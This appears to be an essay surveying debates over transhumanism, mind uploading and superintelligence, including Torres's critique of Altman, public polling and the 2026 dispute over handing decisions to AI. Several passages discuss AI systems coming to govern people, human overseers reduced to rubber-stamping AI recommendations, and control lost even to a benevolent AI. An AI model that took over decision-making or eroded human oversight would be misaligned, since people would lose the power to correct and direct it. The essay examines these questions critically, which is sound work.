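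That goodwill would have to last. Suppose each generation of minds redesigns the next and has a 99 per cent chance of passing on the promise to look after unaltered people. The chance that the promise lasts 100 generations is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Minds that think a thousand times faster than people could get through 100 generations very quickly. They might also find ways to make the promise more reliable, but the humans who depended on it would have no way to check.

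### Would they be our children?

Bill Joy rejected the comparison of robots to children in his 2000 *Wired* article, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He had begun to worry after talking to Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998 and reading his account of people becoming one with robots. Joy doubted that people who downloaded themselves into machines would still be themselves, or even human. He expected a robot's existence to be so unlike a person's that "the robots would in no sense be our children".

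Developments since then partly support Moravec. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they inherit human culture more directly than Joy had reason to expect. But inheriting a culture doesn't guarantee caring about the people who made it, just as a historian can know a vanished people well without sharing their aims.

Joy cited biological weapons as a precedent for giving up dangerous research. The United States had renounced them in 1969, and most countries later banned them by treaty. Kurzweil replied that a broad ban would require a totalitarian government and would drive the work underground, leaving it to less responsible people. The treaty's history partly supports Kurzweil, because the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. Still, the ban kept many other countries from developing such weapons, so a treaty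 can reduce a danger even if it doesn't remove it.

N. Katherine Hayles, an American literary scholar, objected to the idea of a mind without a body. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), she described reading about Moravec's operation and wondering how someone so intelligent could believe in it. She traced the belief to the 1940s, when the engineer Claude Shannon defined information without reference to its meaning. This suited engineers, who had to send all kinds of messages, but other researchers applied the definition to people. The British scientist Donald MacKay proposed a rival definition that included a message's effect on whoever received it. MacKay's definition was less popular, partly because that effect is hard to measure.

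Hayles's history explains how the idea became attractive, but it doesn't show that the idea is false, because people can come to believe something true for poor reasons. Moravec could also agree with her that information always needs some physical medium, since his patient receives a new computer and a new body. They disagree about how much would be lost in the move. The research on flies gives Hayles some support, because hormones and nerves outside the brain also shape behaviour. An upload might therefore need a detailed simulation of the body as well, which would make uploading harder, though not necessarily impossible.

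Her nightmare was a culture of posthumans who regarded their bodies as "fashion accessories", and she hoped for one that used information technology while accepting that people are mortal. That second culture would belong with the fourth answer, even though she called it posthuman.

### Equal rights among unequal minds

The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama was more concerned with how enhanced people would treat everyone else. In 2004 *Foreign Policy* asked eight thinkers to name the world's most dangerous idea, and he chose transhumanism. He argued that people have equal rights because they share a human essence that matters more than differences in beauty, skin colour or intelligence. If some people changed that essence in themselves, they might claim more rights than those they left behind, and people in the poorest countries would be least able to keep up. He also warned that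 good and bad traits are connected, so that people who never felt jealousy, for instance, might never feel love.

Nick Bostrom replied that equal rights don't depend on equal ability or on an unchanging essence. Democracies already give a brilliant physicist and someone with a severe learning disability the same legal protection. Countries have also extended rights to people once excluded because of their sex or race, so they could extend them to posthumans.

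Bostrom is right about the principle, but Fukuyama's fear is also about power. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes observed that even the weakest person is strong enough to kill the strongest, by trickery or with others' help. This rough equality gives people a practical reason to respect one another's rights. The equality would disappear if some people could think a million times faster than others. Moravec's answer was to give transformed people fewer rights instead of more, but the people left on Earth would have to enforce that rule against beings far more capable than themselves.

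Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru find a similar ranking of people in the history of these ideas. Their 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday* groups transhumanism and singularitarianism with five related movements under the acronym TESCREAL. They trace these movements to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres argue that the same ideals now drive the race to build human-level AI, and that this race harms marginalised people while developers promise a utopia. They would prefer AI systems with narrow, well-defined purposes that engineers can test properly.

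The usual reply is that the old eugenicists relied on force, including the compulsory sterilisation of more than 60,000 Americans, while transhumanists defend each person's right to choose. Huxley's career also doesn't show that enhancement is wrong today, just as the internet's military origins don't make email wrong. The paper is stronger on what the movements still share with eugenics, such as the assumption that more intelligence makes a better being and that a small group can recognise what counts as an improvement. But the label covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to halt advanced AI, and others who want to speed it up, so a criticism of one may not apply to the other.

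### Does Altman want humanity to end?

In 2026 Torres applied this criticism to Sam Altman. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* calls him a "pro-extinctionist", someone who thinks humanity should go extinct by being replaced with posthumans. Torres relies mainly on Altman's 2017 essay about merging and his interviews with *The New Yorker*. The quotations support some of the charges better than others.

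| What Torres writes | What Altman said | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| To merge is to become a digital mind | Merging could mean electrodes or friendship with a chatbot, and uploading is "the full-on-crazy version" | Torres treats the most extreme version as the only real one |
| People who don't merge will be enslaved | Without a merge, "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us" | Altman meant a world without any merger, and either side might win |
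| Billionaires will keep everyone else out | Winning means that the science-fiction future "comes true for all of us" | This is Torres's own forecast, and it contradicts Altman's stated aim |
| Altman signed up with Nectome to have his brain digitised | He joined the company's waiting list and told a reporter that he expected uploading to happen | Largely fair, though Nectome offered preservation and not uploading |

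Torres also infers that people must become digital to form one team with AI, because an AI can't become a biological human. Altman never wrote this, and his essay predicted genetic enhancement and brain–machine interfaces, which would leave people with living brains.

Other parts of the account are accurate. Altman called a merger the best case and said of uploading, "I'd love that." Whether this amounts to wanting extinction depends on how extinction is defined. If everybody chose to upload and survived it, *Homo sapiens* would no longer exist, even though nobody had died. Torres would count that as extinction, but Altman presumably would not.

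Torres claims more broadly that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley expects a digital future. Some anecdotes support this. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, reports a dinner at which the host, as one guest paraphrased him, was delighted that his generation would be the last to think about "procreating biologically". But some of Torres's examples count against the claim. As Torres quotes him, Yudkowsky would sacrifice humanity to create superintelligent beings only if that were the one reliable way to do it, and he campaigns to stop anyone from building them.

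### What the public wants

Most Americans don't want to merge with machines if that means having a computer chip in the brain. In November 2021 the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 adults about chips that would let healthy people process information faster and more accurately. About 78 per cent would not want one. Only 13 per cent thought widespread use would be good for society, while 56 per cent called it a bad idea and the rest were unsure. But 77 per cent favoured using implants to help paralysed people move.

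Their objection was therefore mainly to enhancement, not to implants. They were also more willing to accept some other enhancements. When Pew asked about editing a baby's genes to greatly reduce the risk of serious disease, 30 per cent thought it would be good for society, 30 per cent thought it would be bad, and 39 per cent were unsure.

Pew carried out the survey before Neuralink had put an implant in a person, so opinions may have changed. When Pew asked a similar but differently worded question in 2016, 32 per cent wanted a brain device, compared with 20 per cent in 2021. People can also change their minds quickly once a technology works. Many Americans opposed in vitro fertilisation in the 1960s, but a majority approved of it soon after the first such birth in 1978.

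Superintelligence isn't popular either. In an October 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proved safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. The institute has an interest in this result, but the wording alone would not easily explain such a large margin.

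If these figures are roughly right, most people would choose the fourth answer, at least for now. But companies can carry on without their agreement. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses the companies of talking about democracy while deploying dangerous technology without public consent. This accusation doesn't depend on what Altman meant by merging, and it is harder to answer than the charge of wanting extinction.

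### The dispute over handing over decisions

The idea that machines might govern people is older than the word "Singularity" in its present sense. According to Krüger, Good suggested in 1962 that ultraintelligent American and Russian machines might combine into a single world government and guarantee peace, writing, "Oracles of the world unite!"

By 2026 some people who build AI expected something like this, often without enthusiasm. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) described an employee of a large AI laboratory who thought a benevolent AI would end up ruling everyone. He said he didn't prefer this outcome but feared that the alternative was death. In a Harvard lecture that October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called this attitude the "silent consensus" and urged his audience to reject it. He explained that it is a consensus "because people share the intuition that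 it is inevitable", not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

The argument became public on 25 November. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once evidence shows that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive less. Similarly, they argue, if AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical.

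The comparison with self-driving cars leaves out that the passenger still decides where to go. A country can't use safety statistics to decide how to weigh liberty against security, or the interests of the young against those of the old. An AI might predict the results of each policy better than any minister, but people would still disagree about which results they wanted.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will, and saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposed giving AI the power to govern but thought it should often perform particular tasks, such as driving a car or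 designing a cancer drug.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he didn't address his earlier remarks. Most of the remarks Mills had collected concern tasks. In February, for example, he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. One remark, from a 2024 essay, is harder to fit into his distinction. He imagined an economy in which AI systems distributed resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in humans, and deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But he presented this as one possibility and said that the AIs might derive their judgements from human values. He has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. He is willing to delegate a great deal to AI, but that is well short of surrendering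 free will.

AI could also move from doing tasks to governing without anyone deciding that it should. If an official has to approve or reject 1,000 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day, that leaves about 29 seconds for each, and the official will soon approve nearly all of them. Legally, a human would still be making the decisions. Officials would then have the "appearance of being masters" that Vinge described, though he had a godlike slave in mind rather than a government department.

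Amodei's rivals took a firmer line in public. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". According to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Amodei accused such executives of repeating slogans without changing their products, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. Everyone involved had a commercial interest. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and its competitors would gain if voters came to see it as the company that wanted machines to rule.

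On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman made a concrete proposal to limit superintelligence. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI companies would agree on the limits and have to put safeguards in place before each step up. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable.

They worry about losing control even to a benevolent AI, whereas the usual fear is of hostile machines. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI, if it were vastly beyond people's understanding, "may also be beyond our control". They would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control. On this view, good treatment doesn't make up for losing the power to decide. By contrast, benevolence would be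 enough in Vinge's best case and for the employee Teslo met.

The gap between people and AI is hard to measure. An AI can be far ahead of people in one field, such as mathematics, and behind them in another, so a limit based on an average score could still allow a system with dangerous abilities in one field.

The limits would also have to bind every company that could build such a system, including those in other countries. Otherwise, Vinge's argument about competition would apply to any company that refused. Under the current proposal, the companies would agree on the limits among themselves. Humans would then be in charge, but most would have no say in how far AI should go unless governments gave them one.
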